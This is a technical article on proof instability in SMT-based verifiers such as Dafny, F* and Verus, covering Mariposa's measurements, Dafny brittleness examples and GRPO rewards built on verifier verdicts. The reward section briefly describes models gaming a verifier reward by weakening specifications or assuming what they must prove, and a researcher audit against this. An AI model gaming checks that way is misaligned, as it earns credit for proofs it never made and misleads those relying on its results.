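# Proof instability in SMT-based program verifiers and what it does to rewards built on them

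## How a program verifier reaches a verdict, and how the verdict becomes a reward

A program verifier checks a program against a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee. Its verdict covers every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only a sample. The verifier translates the program and specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for a way to make true a formula over integers, arrays, functions and the like, or shows that no way exists. Most such verifiers use Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research.

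The solver's answer on a correct program can change when someone renames a variable, reorders two definitions or picks another random seed, even though the formulas still mean the same thing. Researchers call this well-known weakness proof instability, or brittleness. As a result, a finished proof may fail after an engineer makes a trivial edit. Researchers have also begun to train language models by reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdict, so instability can also change the reward for no logical reason.

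Most of the evidence comes from the verifiers Dafny, F* and Verus. Dafny, which Rustan Leino introduced in 2010, is a programming language with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in its syntax. By default, it combines all the checks for one definition into a single "assertion batch" for Z3. F* (read "F star") is a functional language whose types can carry logical conditions, such as "an integer that is at least zero". It also puts all the obligations of one top-level definition into one query, and splits them up if that query fails without a usable error message. Verus checks programs in Rust, a systems programming language. Lattuada and colleagues (*Verus*, 2023) built it as a driver on top of a modified Rust compiler. A Verus program consists of executable code, specification code and proof code.

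### From source text to query

Consider a method that returns an upper bound for the numbers in an array. A Verus version of it is the running example of Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, which presents a small SMT solver specialized for program verification. A Dafny version looks like this:

```
method UpperBound(s: array<int>) returns (ub: int)
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < s.Length ==> s[k] <= ub
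{
  ub := 0;
  var n := 0;
  while n < s.Length
    invariant 0 <= n <= s.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> s[k] <= ub
  {
    if s[n] > ub { ub := s[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line states the postcondition, which is that every element of the array is at most `ub`. The two `invariant` lines state what holds each time execution reaches the top of the loop. They are proof annotations, which help the verifier without changing the computation. The verifier cannot run the loop for every possible array length, so it reasons about one arbitrary iteration. It needs the invariants because they are all it may assume about the earlier iterations.

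The loop gives rise to three main obligations. The invariants must hold on entry, which is easy here: `n` is 0, and no index lies below 0. They must imply the postcondition on exit, which is also easy, because the loop stops when `n` has reached the array's length and the second invariant then coincides with the postcondition. And each iteration must preserve them. (Dafny also checks that `s[n]` never reads outside the array and that the loop terminates.)

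Preservation takes the most work. For the second invariant, the query, meaning the formula that goes to the solver, looks like this once simplified:

```
(1)  0 <= n < len
(2)  for all k:  0 <= k < n  implies  s(k) <= ub
(3)  new_ub = (if s(n) > ub then s(n) else ub)
(4)  NOT (for all k:  0 <= k < n+1  implies  s(k) <= new_ub)
```

Lines 1 to 3 are the assumptions: the index is in range, the invariant holds at the start of the iteration, and the loop body has updated the bound. Line 4 is the *negation* of the goal. The goal is negated because the verifier has to establish that it holds in every situation that meets the assumptions, while the solver only determines whether *some* situation satisfies a set of formulas. If no situation satisfies lines 1 to 4 together, the goal holds wherever the assumptions do.

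In this case, no values satisfy all four lines. Suppose some did. By line 4, there would be an index j, with 0 ≤ j < n+1, for which s(j) > new_ub. By line 3, new_ub is the larger of ub and s(n), so neither exceeds it. If j < n, line 2 gives s(j) ≤ ub, and therefore s(j) ≤ new_ub. Otherwise j = n, because j is an integer below n+1, and again s(j) ≤ new_ub. Both cases contradict s(j) > new_ub.

A solver takes the same steps, with a separate component for each. It invents a name for the offending index, applies line 2 to that index, splits the problem into the two cases, derives j = n by integer arithmetic, and concludes s(j) = s(n) from the rule that equal arguments give equal results. The four lines above are far shorter than the original Verus query, which Shah and colleagues report runs to about 6,000 lines. The query is this long because Verus puts a prelude of axioms about vectors and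 other standard constructs before every goal. For F*, the encoding of the basic modules alone takes about 150,000 lines, even when the user's module is tiny.

### What the solver's answer tells the user

| Answer | What the solver has found | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | Nothing satisfies the assumptions together with the negated goal | Proved |
| sat | A situation that satisfies all of them | A counterexample: the program, the specification or an annotation needs repair |
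| unknown | Neither a contradiction nor a counterexample it can confirm | Not proved, though the goal may be true |
| timeout, or resource limit reached | Nothing before the search hit its cap | Not proved, though the goal may be true and a larger cap may help |

A program passes only if the solver answers "unsat". The other three answers lead to rejection, although only "sat" shows that something is wrong, and "sat" is uncommon on verification queries. *The Axiom Profiler*, a paper by Becker, Müller and Summers on a debugging tool for Z3, gives a small query about a sorted array on which the solver creates about 5,000 instances of "for all" statements and then returns "unknown". The solver has a candidate counterexample, but it cannot exclude that some instance it never created would rule the candidate out.

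F* prints the solver's reason along with its answer. "Incomplete quantifiers" means that the solver ran out of useful steps, and "canceled" means that it hit its resource limit, a cap on solver steps used in place of a time limit. An "unknown" may only mean that a setting was too low, as an example in the F* documentation shows. F* limits how many times Z3 may unfold a recursive definition. The assertion that the factorial of 3 is 6 comes back "unknown" with a limit of 0 or 2, but passes in 48 milliseconds with a limit of 4.

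A verifier can reject a correct program because the proof lacks information the solver needs. Without its second invariant, `UpperBound` still returns an upper bound, but Dafny rejects it. After the loop, the remaining assumptions fix `n` but don't relate `ub` to anything, so the query for the postcondition has a counterexample. *SMT solving and automation*, a chapter of the Verus guide, lists missing invariants among the ordinary reasons a true assertion fails, along with function bodies that the verifier hides by default and gaps in the library's axioms. Adding proof text fixes these failures. The term *spurious failure* covers only the rejection of a program whose queries are valid and which the same solver accepts in another, equivalent form.

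### Statements with "for all"

Lines 2 and 4 make such queries hard because they contain "for all". Microsoft's online guide to Z3 describes the solver as a decision procedure for a range of theories, provided the formulas contain no quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). A decision procedure always ends with a correct yes or no. Quantifiers remove that guarantee, and better engineering can't restore it, because no algorithm can decide first-order logic in general. Multiplying two variables causes a similar problem because arbitrary facts about such products are also undecidable, and the solver falls back on heuristics that often fail to find an answer.

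"For all k" stands for infinitely many instances, one for each k, so the solver has to choose which of them to create. Verifiers guide this choice with *triggers*, also called patterns. A trigger is a shape of term attached to a "for all" statement, and the solver creates an instance whenever a term of that shape appears in the search. If line 2 has the trigger s(k), the term s(j) from the negated goal matches it, and the solver creates the instance of line 2 for k = j, which is the one the proof needs. Matching takes known equalities into account, so a term also matches if it is known to equal a term of the right shape. This technique is called E-matching.

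A trigger can be too strict. Suppose a query states that f(g(x)) = x for all x, that g(a) = g(b), and that a and b differ. These statements contradict each other, because applying f to both sides of the second gives a = b. With the trigger f(g(x)), Z3 misses the contradiction because the query contains no other term of the form f(g(...)), so Z3 never applies the "for all" statement. With the looser trigger g(x), the terms g(a) and g(b) produce both of the necessary instances. Microsoft's guide uses this pair of triggers as an example and calls the method "inherently incomplete". *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (extended version)* (2021) points out that users of a verifier then get an error message about correct code.

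Loosening triggers can cause a *matching loop*, in which each instance contains a new term that matches the same trigger, so the solver keeps creating instances without end. The F* documentation builds one from the true statement that for every natural number x there is a natural number y whose factorial exceeds x. Z3 uses "x is a natural number" as the trigger, and each instance introduces a new natural number y that matches it. With this assumption in scope, the check that the factorial of 3 is 6 fails after 5.6 seconds and 57,046 instances. The whole session needed fewer than 500 instances without the assumption.

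Z3 has heuristics for breaking such loops, and a loop may do no visible harm for a long time. Becker and colleagues observe that slowdowns tend to appear only once the loop's quantifier instances interact with enough other reasoning, so a small extension to a program can expose a fault that was already there. Queries from Dafny's own test suite contain 2,500 quantifiers on average, so there are many opportunities for such interactions.

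### Where seeds, order and limits come in

Triggers narrow the search, but the solver must still choose which case to examine first, whether to try a new proposition as true or as false, and which waiting instance to add next. These choices don't change what is true, but they affect what the solver finds in time. Shah and colleagues describe several such choices in Sundance. Their solver adds at most 85 waiting instances in a first batch. It also computes all matches of a round before adding any instance, so that the order of adding cannot influence the matches. This change alone raised the number of Verus queries solved in their development set by 0.6%. Trying new propositions as false first made performance worse on many benchmarks.

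Solvers settle some of the open choices with pseudo-random numbers, which depend on the seed. They settle others by the order of items in an internal data structure, and Dafny's documentation warns that the names of definitions and their position in the file can influence this order. Z3 is therefore deterministic only when a fresh process receives identical input. Renaming a variable, or repeating a query in the same session, may change the answer.

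Resource limits can turn these differences in effort into differences in verdict. Verus counts a query that reaches its limit as a failure, even if the solver would have found a proof with slightly more effort. In the F* example with the matching loop, the proof failed after 14 seconds with the limit doubled, then succeeded on a second try. Limiting counted steps instead of running time at least removes the effects of processor speed and other work on the computer, because the count for a given query stays the same on the same build of Z3 and the same platform.

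### Failing to prove a truth, and proving a falsehood

A solver is *sound* if every "unsat" it returns is correct, so that it never proves anything false. It is *complete* if it proves everything true. Z3 is meant to be sound, but it cannot be complete on queries with quantifiers. Its only errors should therefore be failures to prove true statements.

Instability is a form of incompleteness. If the solver returns "unsat" for one query and "unknown" for another with the same meaning, the "unsat" reflects an actual contradiction, which exists in both queries because they are equivalent. The acceptance is therefore correct and the rejection is spurious, so a flip between them is not evidence that the program is wrong.

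The argument assumes that the solver is free of bugs, and no one has established that for Z3. It has over half a million lines of C++, Shah and colleagues note that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers, and today's verifiers do not check the solver's proofs. Users can also obtain "unsat" without a proof. Dafny's verifier takes whatever is in an `assume` statement as true, and F* can forward user-supplied text to Z3, so adding a single line that asserts "false" makes every query pass. A verifier can accept a wrong program in any of these ways, but each requires a bug in the solver or a change in what it is asked to prove, and renaming a variable does not introduce either one.

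### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A *verifier reward* is a score computed from a program verifier's output. The simplest version is 1 if the verifier accepts the program and 0 otherwise. Training on such a reward is a special case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes it, a programmatic check replaces a learned model of human preferences. In the survey's terms, a spurious failure is a false negative, a correct answer that the checker rejects.

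Proofs are an attractive basis for rewards because a model can pass a set of unit tests and still be wrong on inputs the tests omit, whereas a proof covers those inputs too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify two difficulties in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. A bare pass or fail gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, so they score each attempt by the weighted share of its proof obligations that the verifier can discharge, with a large bonus for a complete proof. A model can also collect the reward by weakening the specification or assuming what it was supposed to prove, so they audit each submission for both.

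To turn rewards into changes in the model, they use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an answer ought to do and compare the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops that network, as *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, explains. It samples a group of G answers to the same task and compares them with one another. If answer i receives the reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

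$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share p of the group passes, the formula gives an accepted answer an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a rejected one −√(p/(1−p)). In a group of eight with four acceptances, these are +1 and −1. With one acceptance, the lone success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With seven, each success gets +0.38 and the lone failure −2.65. A rejection therefore weighs most on tasks that the model usually solves. Dividing by the standard deviation contributes to this, because it doubles the raw difference from the mean when half the group passes and triples it when one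 or seven of eight do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the effect among GRPO's biases.

The same textbook notes that every token of an answer receives the same advantage. When the verifier accepts a program, training therefore reinforces the whole text equally, including both the invariant the proof needed and any assertion that did nothing. The formula also doesn't distinguish deserved verdicts from undeserved ones. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

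If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no training signal. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore removes such groups from training.

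## Mariposa: how often equivalent queries get different answers

For years, the evidence on proof instability came from engineers' complaints. The developers of Ironclad Apps, a set of verified applications, reported it in 2014 for queries that multiply variables. The team behind Komodo, a verified security hypervisor, later called it "the most frustrating recurring problem". These reports showed the problem was real but gave little idea of how common it was. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic measurement of instability, and most later work builds on it.

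Mariposa is a tool that rewrites a query many times without changing its meaning, runs the solver on every variant, and classifies the query by the share of variants the solver proves. The study covered eight versions of Z3, from 2015 to January 2023. It generated over three million rewritten queries and took more than 578 CPU days. Its figures, which describe Z3 as of early 2023, have become the usual reference point.

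### The queries

Zhou and colleagues extracted every query from six finished verification projects. The projects cover only four systems, because two exist in two versions.

| Project | Verifier | Lines of source | Queries | Unstable on Z3 4.12.1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, a security hypervisor | Dafny | 26,000 | 2,054 | 103 | 5.01% |
| Komodo, partly rewritten | Serval | 4,000 | 773 | 4 | 0.52% |
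| VeriBetrKV, a key-value store | Dafny | 44,000 | 5,325 | 155 | 2.91% |
| VeriBetrKV with linear types | Dafny, customized | 49,000 | 5,600 | 175 | 3.13% |
| DICE*, a secure boot protocol | F* | 25,000 | 1,536 | 12 | 0.78% |
| vWasm, a sandboxing compiler | F* | 15,000 | 1,755 | 4 | 0.23% |
| Total | | | 17,043 | 453 | 2.66% |

The last two columns come from counting the unstable queries in the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published with the study. They give the total as 2.6%. The Serval framework restricts developers to a decidable part of logic, for instance by requiring a fixed bound on every loop, so a solver can in principle always reach an answer. The VeriBetrKV developers adopted linear types, which track ownership of memory, to simplify reasoning about the heap.

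All of these queries should return "unsat" because they come from finished proofs, so any other answer means the solver failed to find a proof.

### Three changes that preserve meaning

Mariposa makes three kinds of change to a query, producing copies called mutants. All three roughly match things that developers do or that verifiers already offer as an option.

*Assertion shuffling* puts the formulas of a query in a different order. The invariant query for `UpperBound`, for example, might become:

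```
(3)  new_ub = (if s(n) > ub then s(n) else ub)
(1)  0 <= n < len
(4)  NOT (for all k:  0 <= k < n+1  implies  s(k) <= new_ub)
(2)  for all k:  0 <= k < n  implies  s(k) <= ub
```

The order of the four lines does not affect whether any values satisfy them all. Moving a lemma or a method elsewhere in a source file reorders the query in roughly this way.

*Symbol renaming* changes every occurrence of a name in the same way, so the formula keeps its meaning. Line 2 might become "for all a: 0 <= a < b implies c(a) <= d". Symbols are renamed like this whenever a programmer renames a variable, a type or a method.

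*Reseeding* gives the solver a different random seed and leaves the text of the query, and therefore its meaning, unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues require more than logical equivalence between a query and its mutant, because all queries whose correct answer is "unsat" are logically equivalent. A one-line query that asserts "false" is equivalent to a 6,000-line query from Verus, but nobody expects the solver to perform similarly on both. Their standard also requires that every proof of the original correspond to a proof of the mutant, and that every symbol and command in one have a counterpart in the other. A mutant thus has the same size and structure as the original, so it is reasonable to expect similar performance on both.

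### How sixty runs become a classification

A query's pass rate is the share of its mutants that the solver proves. No one can compute it exactly, because a query with just 100 assertions has about 9 × 10^157 possible orders. Mariposa therefore samples 60 mutants for each of the three methods, or 180 per query, and estimates the pass rate for each method separately.

Zhou and colleagues call a query *unsolvable* if its true pass rate is below 5%, *stable* if it is 95% or more, and *unstable* if it lies between. Because 60 mutants are only a sample, they use a Z-test, a standard test of whether an observed share differs from a threshold by more than chance would explain. If the observed pass rate is $\hat r$ and the threshold is $r_0$, the test computes

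$$z = \frac{\hat r - r_0}{\sqrt{r_0(1-r_0)/60}}$$

and treats the difference as real if z lies more than about 1.64 from zero in the relevant direction, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Mariposa first tests whether the pass rate is below 5%, then whether it is below 95%, then whether it is at least 95%. If none of the tests gives a clear result, the query is *inconclusive*.

Under this formula, a query is unsolvable if none of its 60 mutants pass and stable if all of them do. It is unstable if 1 to 54 pass, subject to a check on running time, and inconclusive if 55 to 59 pass. The unstable label therefore covers queries that the solver almost never proves and queries that it proves nine times out of ten, but not queries that fail only once or twice in 60 attempts.

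The three methods can give a query different labels. Mariposa ignores inconclusive results and, if the remaining methods give the same label, uses that one. Otherwise, it labels the query unstable. For example, if the solver proves every shuffled mutant but none of the reseeded ones, the query counts as unstable even though neither method alone produced mixed results.

The running-time check keeps Mariposa from labelling a query "unstable" just because its runs finish close to the time limit. Each run had 60 seconds, and Mariposa counted a timeout as a failure. If the solver needed 55 to 65 seconds for every mutant of a query, about half the mutants would fail even though the solver's behaviour was quite regular. When the results are mixed, Mariposa therefore averages the times of the successful runs. If the average is 48 seconds or more (80% of the limit), it does not label the query "unstable".

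This rule makes sense for a study of solvers, but it makes the published rate a conservative estimate of how often verdicts flip, because a verifier with a fixed limit would still reject those mutants and a training system would still give them zero reward.

Zhou and colleagues set the time limit in seconds rather than in the solver's own step count, because that count omits some of the solver's work and isn't comparable between versions. Their 60-second limit was generous, since most of the projects had used limits under 30 seconds during development.

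### What the study found

Most queries were stable in every project and on every version of Z3. On the newest version, 2.6% of all queries were unstable, and the rate reached 5.0% in the Dafny version of Komodo.

The three Dafny projects account for 433 of the 453 unstable queries. Their combined rate is 3.3%, against 0.5% for the two F* projects. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the verifiers because the projects differ in subject and size, vWasm's developers had worked hard on stability, and the Dafny projects became less stable on Z3 versions newer than those their developers had used. Only 60 of the 453 queries were also unstable on the Z3 version in their project's published artifact, so a large part of the overall 2.6% rate comes from running old proofs on a newer solver.

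The Serval version of Komodo lacks some features of the Dafny version, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison without the Dafny queries for attestation, which have no counterpart in Serval. The Dafny version's instability rate fell only from 5.01% to 4.27%, still about eight times Serval's. They think Serval's restriction to decidable logic may explain the gap, but note that the two versions also differ in other features and proof goals.

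**Raising the solver's time limit does little to reduce instability.** Zhou and colleagues varied the limit from 10 to 150 seconds on the Dafny versions of Komodo and VeriBetrKV, using the newest Z3. The share of unsolvable queries fell as the limit rose, since some queries just need longer. The share of unstable queries fluctuated at first and then stayed about the same. Most unstable queries remained unstable when given another 10 seconds. Another 60 seconds stabilized somewhat more of them in Komodo, but made almost no difference in VeriBetrKV beyond a limit of 30 seconds.

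A later paper, *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain this. It reports that most failing mutants either use up the whole time limit or fail within the first 10 seconds. A longer limit makes no difference when the solver returns "unknown" early.

No single mutation finds every unstable query. Of the 103 unstable queries in the Dafny version of Komodo, 38 (36.9%) showed up only under shuffling, 7 (6.8%) only under renaming and 4 (3.9%) only under reseeding. Shuffling found the most unstable queries overall, and reseeding the fewest, at every time limit compared.

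The easiest way to test for instability is to rerun a query with new seeds. Dafny and F* have both offered this as an option, and Dafny has since added shuffling and renaming. But a proof that passes with ten different seeds may still fail when someone moves a lemma. In Komodo, reseeding alone would have missed at least 45 of the 103 unstable queries.

The running time of a stable query can vary considerably across its mutants. For most stable queries, the standard deviation was below one second, but for some it exceeded 10 seconds. The published benchmark contains 302 stable queries with a standard deviation above six seconds. These queries passed because the limit was 60 seconds, and some of their mutants would fail under a tighter one.

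The original queries showed no clear advantage over their mutants, even though the developers had kept adjusting them until they passed. Zhou and colleagues compared each original's running time with the median of its mutants. The two were generally within 50% of each other in Komodo and almost identical in vWasm. In a few Komodo cases, the original timed out while some mutants succeeded.

The comparison, however, used the newest Z3, while the developers had adjusted their proofs to an older version. Any advantage from fitting a proof to the older version's quirks could have disappeared with the upgrade. The result therefore doesn't show whether proofs that passed under a given solver do better than their mutants under that same solver, which is the case that applies to a model in training.

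Zhou and colleagues distilled the data into a public benchmark of 453 unstable and 482 stable queries, on which researchers have since tested repairs.

### From finished projects to fresh proofs

Zhou and colleagues caution that six projects can't represent all of program verification. They applied each mutation separately, and combining mutations might expose more instability. The rates also depend on their thresholds and limits.

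The results apply only to Z3. Zhou and colleagues had planned to include cvc5, another widely used solver, but it could not parse the queries because Dafny and F* rely on features and syntax specific to Z3. When the queries from the Dafny version of Komodo were converted to a format cvc5 accepts, it solved only about 14% of them. Zhou and colleagues describe the queries as "overfitted" to Z3. The verifiers and their users have therefore adapted to a particular solver before anyone trains a model.

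The study's most important limitation is that the projects it tested were finished. Developers do not usually test for instability, but they tend to fix the proofs that break most often. Zhou and colleagues therefore think their results probably understate instability in projects still being developed. Shah and colleagues repeat this expectation in their 2025 proposal, but neither group measured instability during development.

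It seems reasonable to infer that unstable queries are more common in proofs a language model has just written than the 2.6% Mariposa found in finished projects, because nobody has yet removed the parts that break. But the rate could well be lower than 2.6% for short programs checked with a fixed solver version. A model in training often writes short, self-contained programs, while the Mariposa projects run to tens of thousands of lines and give the solver far more surrounding material that can misdirect its search. A training system can also keep a single version of Z3 throughout, and much of the instability Mariposa found appeared only after upgrades.

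The denominator also changes, because Mariposa's queries all come from finished proofs, while many of a model's early attempts are wrong and the verifier correctly rejects them.

The 2.6% is the share of queries that are unstable, not the chance that a verdict flips. If a query has pass rate r, the chance that two randomly chosen mutants of it get different verdicts is 2r(1−r), which is 50% at a pass rate of 50% and 18% at a pass rate of 90%. Even if every unstable query had a pass rate of 50%, unstable queries would produce a disagreement in only about 1.3% of all such comparisons.

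A small rate of instability per query can mean a noticeable rate per program, because a program usually needs several queries to pass. If a program produces ten queries, and each has an independent 2.6% chance of being unstable, the chance that at least one is unstable is 1 − 0.974^10, or about 23%. Real instability clusters, as the gap between Komodo and vWasm shows, so assuming independence overstates how many programs are affected.

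### Do harder queries vary more?

Pass rates ignore time unless a run hits the limit. If the solver proves some mutants in one second and others in fifty, the pass rate is still 100%. Mariposa reports the standard deviation for such queries, but slow queries tend to have larger standard deviations simply because they are slow. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, correct for this by dividing the standard deviation σ of the running times by their mean μ. The result is the coefficient of variation:

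$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

A query whose mutants take 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, has a CV of 0.1. If the average and the standard deviation are both 2 seconds, the CV is 1, although the spread in seconds is smaller.

Evans and colleagues use bootstrapping to check how reliable a CV is. They repeatedly resample the measured times, compute a new CV for each sample, and see how much the results vary. They call a query unstable if the lower end of the CV's 95% confidence interval is at least 1, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. When some mutants time out, their true running times are unknown, so Evans and colleagues instead use pass rates with Mariposa's thresholds of 5% and 95%.

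They applied the method to 60,000 mutants on Z3 and cvc5. They used only assertion shuffling, and the time limit was twenty minutes. The queries came from three sources. Bounded model checkers search for ways a program could reach an error within a limited number of steps. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs lead a program down which path. The remaining queries came from the 2025 solver competition. For each source, Evans and colleagues took one random selection and one "hard" selection of queries on which at least one of the two solvers had timed out. The results for Z3 were:

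| Source | Selection | Mean time (seconds) | CV | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | random | 72 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Bounded model checking | hard | 751 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Solver competition | random | 182 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Solver competition | hard | 1,111 | 0.04 | 14% |
| Symbolic execution | random | 1 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Symbolic execution | hard | 11 | 0.19 | 1% |

In some cases, the fastest order of the assertions took the solver almost no time, while the original needed nearly sixteen minutes.

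Evans and colleagues conclude that harder queries vary more. Their main evidence is a regression on the queries for which every mutant finished. Queries with a higher CV tended to have a longer average running time, and the relationship was far too strong to be chance (t = 10.5 with 263 degrees of freedom). Because the CV divides the standard deviation by the mean, the result doesn't simply reflect the larger spreads of slow queries.

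They also cite higher CVs in the hard selections as support, but their figures are mixed. Across both solvers, five pairs of selections can be compared, and the hard selection has the higher CV in three and the lower CV in two. For hard competition queries on Z3, the CV falls to 0.04. One likely reason is that only 11% of those mutants finished, so the CV reflects the few queries that never timed out. The regression is better evidence, although it also leaves out the hardest queries.

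None of these queries came from Dafny, F* or Verus. Zhou and colleagues caution that queries from symbolic execution and model checking may differ from those of program verifiers, which usually combine several theories with "for all" statements. We can therefore infer little about a verifier reward from the percentages in the table. The general pattern may still hold for program verifiers, in which case correct programs would fail spuriously most often on difficult tasks.

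### The proposed competition track

Solver developers have little incentive to improve stability if nobody scores it. The annual SMT competition, SMT-COMP, ranks solvers by how many benchmark queries they solve. Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the lack of stability benchmarks might be one reason some projects had become less stable with new versions of Z3. In August 2025, Shah and colleagues proposed adding a separate instability track to the competition. Marijn Heule, who had also worked on Mariposa, presented the idea at the annual SMT Workshop, according to its programme, *SMT 2025* (2025).

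Mariposa would classify each query for each solver. The benchmarks would come from Dafny, F* and Verus projects, including ten large Verus systems for which the proposal cites a 1% instability rate. Shah and colleagues offered several scoring rules for discussion. The simplest counts the queries that a solver proves stably. Another subtracts the number of unstable queries from that count, so an unstable query scores lower than one the solver consistently fails to prove.

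The choice of rule could decide which solver wins. Suppose one solver handles 900 of 1,000 queries stably, is unstable on 60 and fails on 40, while a second handles 880 stably, is unstable on 10 and fails on 110. The first solver wins under the simple count, but subtracting unstable queries leaves it with 840 to the second solver's 870. A third rule adds up running times and counts each unstable or unsolvable query as twice the time limit.

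Shah and colleagues also listed drawbacks. Solvers other than Z3 would probably do badly at first, because the verifiers generate queries designed with Z3 in mind. Running many mutants of each query also takes a lot of computation, although verification queries usually need a time limit of 60 seconds or less, compared with twenty minutes in the competition.

The competition had not adopted the track by its 2026 edition. The rules (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*) list five tracks: single queries, incremental solving, unsatisfiable cores, model validation and parallel solving. The final call for solvers in May 2026 announced no instability track, and the programme of the SMT Workshop that July had no talk on one.

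The organizers gave no reason in the rules, but computing time was already a concern. The 2025 competition took 9.98 CPU years, and they reduced the number of benchmarks for 2026 to keep the total manageable. Sixty mutants per method would multiply the work for every query in the new track.

SMT-COMP scrambles its benchmarks slightly before a run. Winterer and colleagues explain that this prevents solvers from recognizing a benchmark by its syntax and returning a stored answer. Measuring stability would require running each solver on many scrambled versions of the same query and comparing the answers.

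## Dafny: small edits to source code that change the verdict

Mariposa rewrites queries that a verifier has already produced, whereas Dafny users edit the program itself. A single edit can add or remove facts in a query, as well as change names and order. The December 2023 Dafny blog post *What is brittleness?* works through a short program that Dafny's developers wrote to show how sensitive the verdict can be.

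### Adding two fractions

The program defines `rat` as the type of rational numbers, which are real numbers x such that x = n/m for some integers n and m with m > 0. The "for some" is an existential quantifier, and it appears in almost every query because it is part of the type.

The function `add` takes two of these numbers, x and y. It has two postconditions: `ensures Rational(add(x,y))`, which requires the result to be rational, and `ensures add(x, y) == x + y`. The body picks integers that represent x as n1/m1 and y as n2/m2, and adds the fractions by the usual rule:

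$$r = \frac{n_1 m_2 + n_2 m_1}{m_1 m_2}$$

It then asserts `Rational(r)` and returns r. The function is correct for all inputs.

Dafny 3.13.1 accepts `add`, but Dafny 4.x, which began with version 4.0 in March 2023 (Dafny, 2023), rejects the same program text. The verifier changed between the 3.x and 4.x releases, and so did the solver, because Dafny switched to a different default version of Z3.

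Small edits can also change the verdict within version 3.13.1:

| Edit to `add` | What it changes | Result under Dafny 3.13.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add `var r1 := x + y`, which nothing uses | Nothing the function computes or promises | Rejected: a postcondition isn't proved |
| Remove `ensures Rational(add(x,y))` | The function promises less and computes the same | Rejected: the other postcondition isn't proved |
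| Add `assert r == x + y` | Nothing the function computes or promises | Accepted, at a much higher cost to the solver |

After the first edit, Dafny fails to prove `r == x + y`, although the solver proves it when the user asserts it directly.

Removing the `Rational` clause makes the proof of the other postcondition fail. This failure is odder, because Dafny has less to prove without the clause. The line `assert Rational(r)` still asserts the same fact just before the function returns, and the result type `rat` requires it anyway.

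Both rejections are spurious failures. Mariposa's three changes keep the content of the query, so they could not have produced either one. Mariposa's instability rates therefore leave out source edits like these.

### When the failure is somewhere else

In `add`, the edit and the failure are in the same function, but an edit can also cause a failure elsewhere. *Introducing DARUM* (2025), a post by a former member of a Dafny team at the software company Consensys, describes the typical case, in which a developer changes a minor detail in one method and an unchanged method in the same file times out.

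In 2016, Dafny's developers called this sensitivity to small edits the butterfly effect and profiled Z3 on Dafny programs to find its cause. In many spurious failures, they found that an unrelated edit had sent Z3's search into a matching loop it had not entered before.

Many of the loops came from poor triggers. At the time, Dafny attached no triggers to the "for all" statements that users wrote, so Z3 chose them from the encoded formula. Dafny encodes `a[x]` as a read from a model of memory, using a helper function that turns the index `x` into a memory location. If Z3 picks that helper as the trigger, it creates an instance whenever the program indexes any array, not just `a`. Z3 also didn't check whether its choices could cause loops. For example, the trigger `a[i]` causes a loop in the statement that `a[i] ≤ a[i+1]` for every `i`, because each instance contains `a[i+1]`, which matches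 the trigger again.

The developers moved the choice of triggers into Dafny, where the terms still have the form the user wrote. Dafny now collects the possible triggers and discards any whose instances could contain a new match. This can make the remaining triggers too strict. Suppose a user states that for every x, P(x) holds and Q(x) implies P(x+1). Dafny discards the trigger P(x) because it could loop through P(x+1). That leaves only Q(x), so the solver can't conclude P(0) unless a Q term appears. Dafny therefore splits the statement in two, so that "for every x, P(x)" can safely use P(x) as its trigger while the implication keeps Q(x).

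They tested the change on about 350 files from Dafny's test suite, with ten seeds each. Roughly 70% of the files were stable both before and after the change. Across the suite, running times varied slightly less between seeds. The gain in speed was clearer. On 48 files from IronFleet, a project that verified distributed systems, total time fell from 64 minutes to 39.

About 55 of the 350 test files stopped verifying when Dafny first chose the triggers instead of leaving the choice to Z3. Loop detection and splitting repaired about 20 of them. About ten of the others had passed only because Z3 had been using very unspecific triggers and creating large numbers of instances. Those programs were correct, but they needed extra annotations once Dafny chose better triggers.

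Better triggers did not eliminate the instability. In *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, Chen and Furia (2018) studied Boogie, the language Dafny translates programs into before generating queries. They wrote a correct Boogie program with five declarations and tried all 120 orders. Boogie accepted exactly half of them, and Chen and Furia found no simple rule for which orders worked. They then translated the 120 versions for Why3, another verifier that can use Z3, and it proved them all, so the way Boogie writes its formulas is part of the cause.

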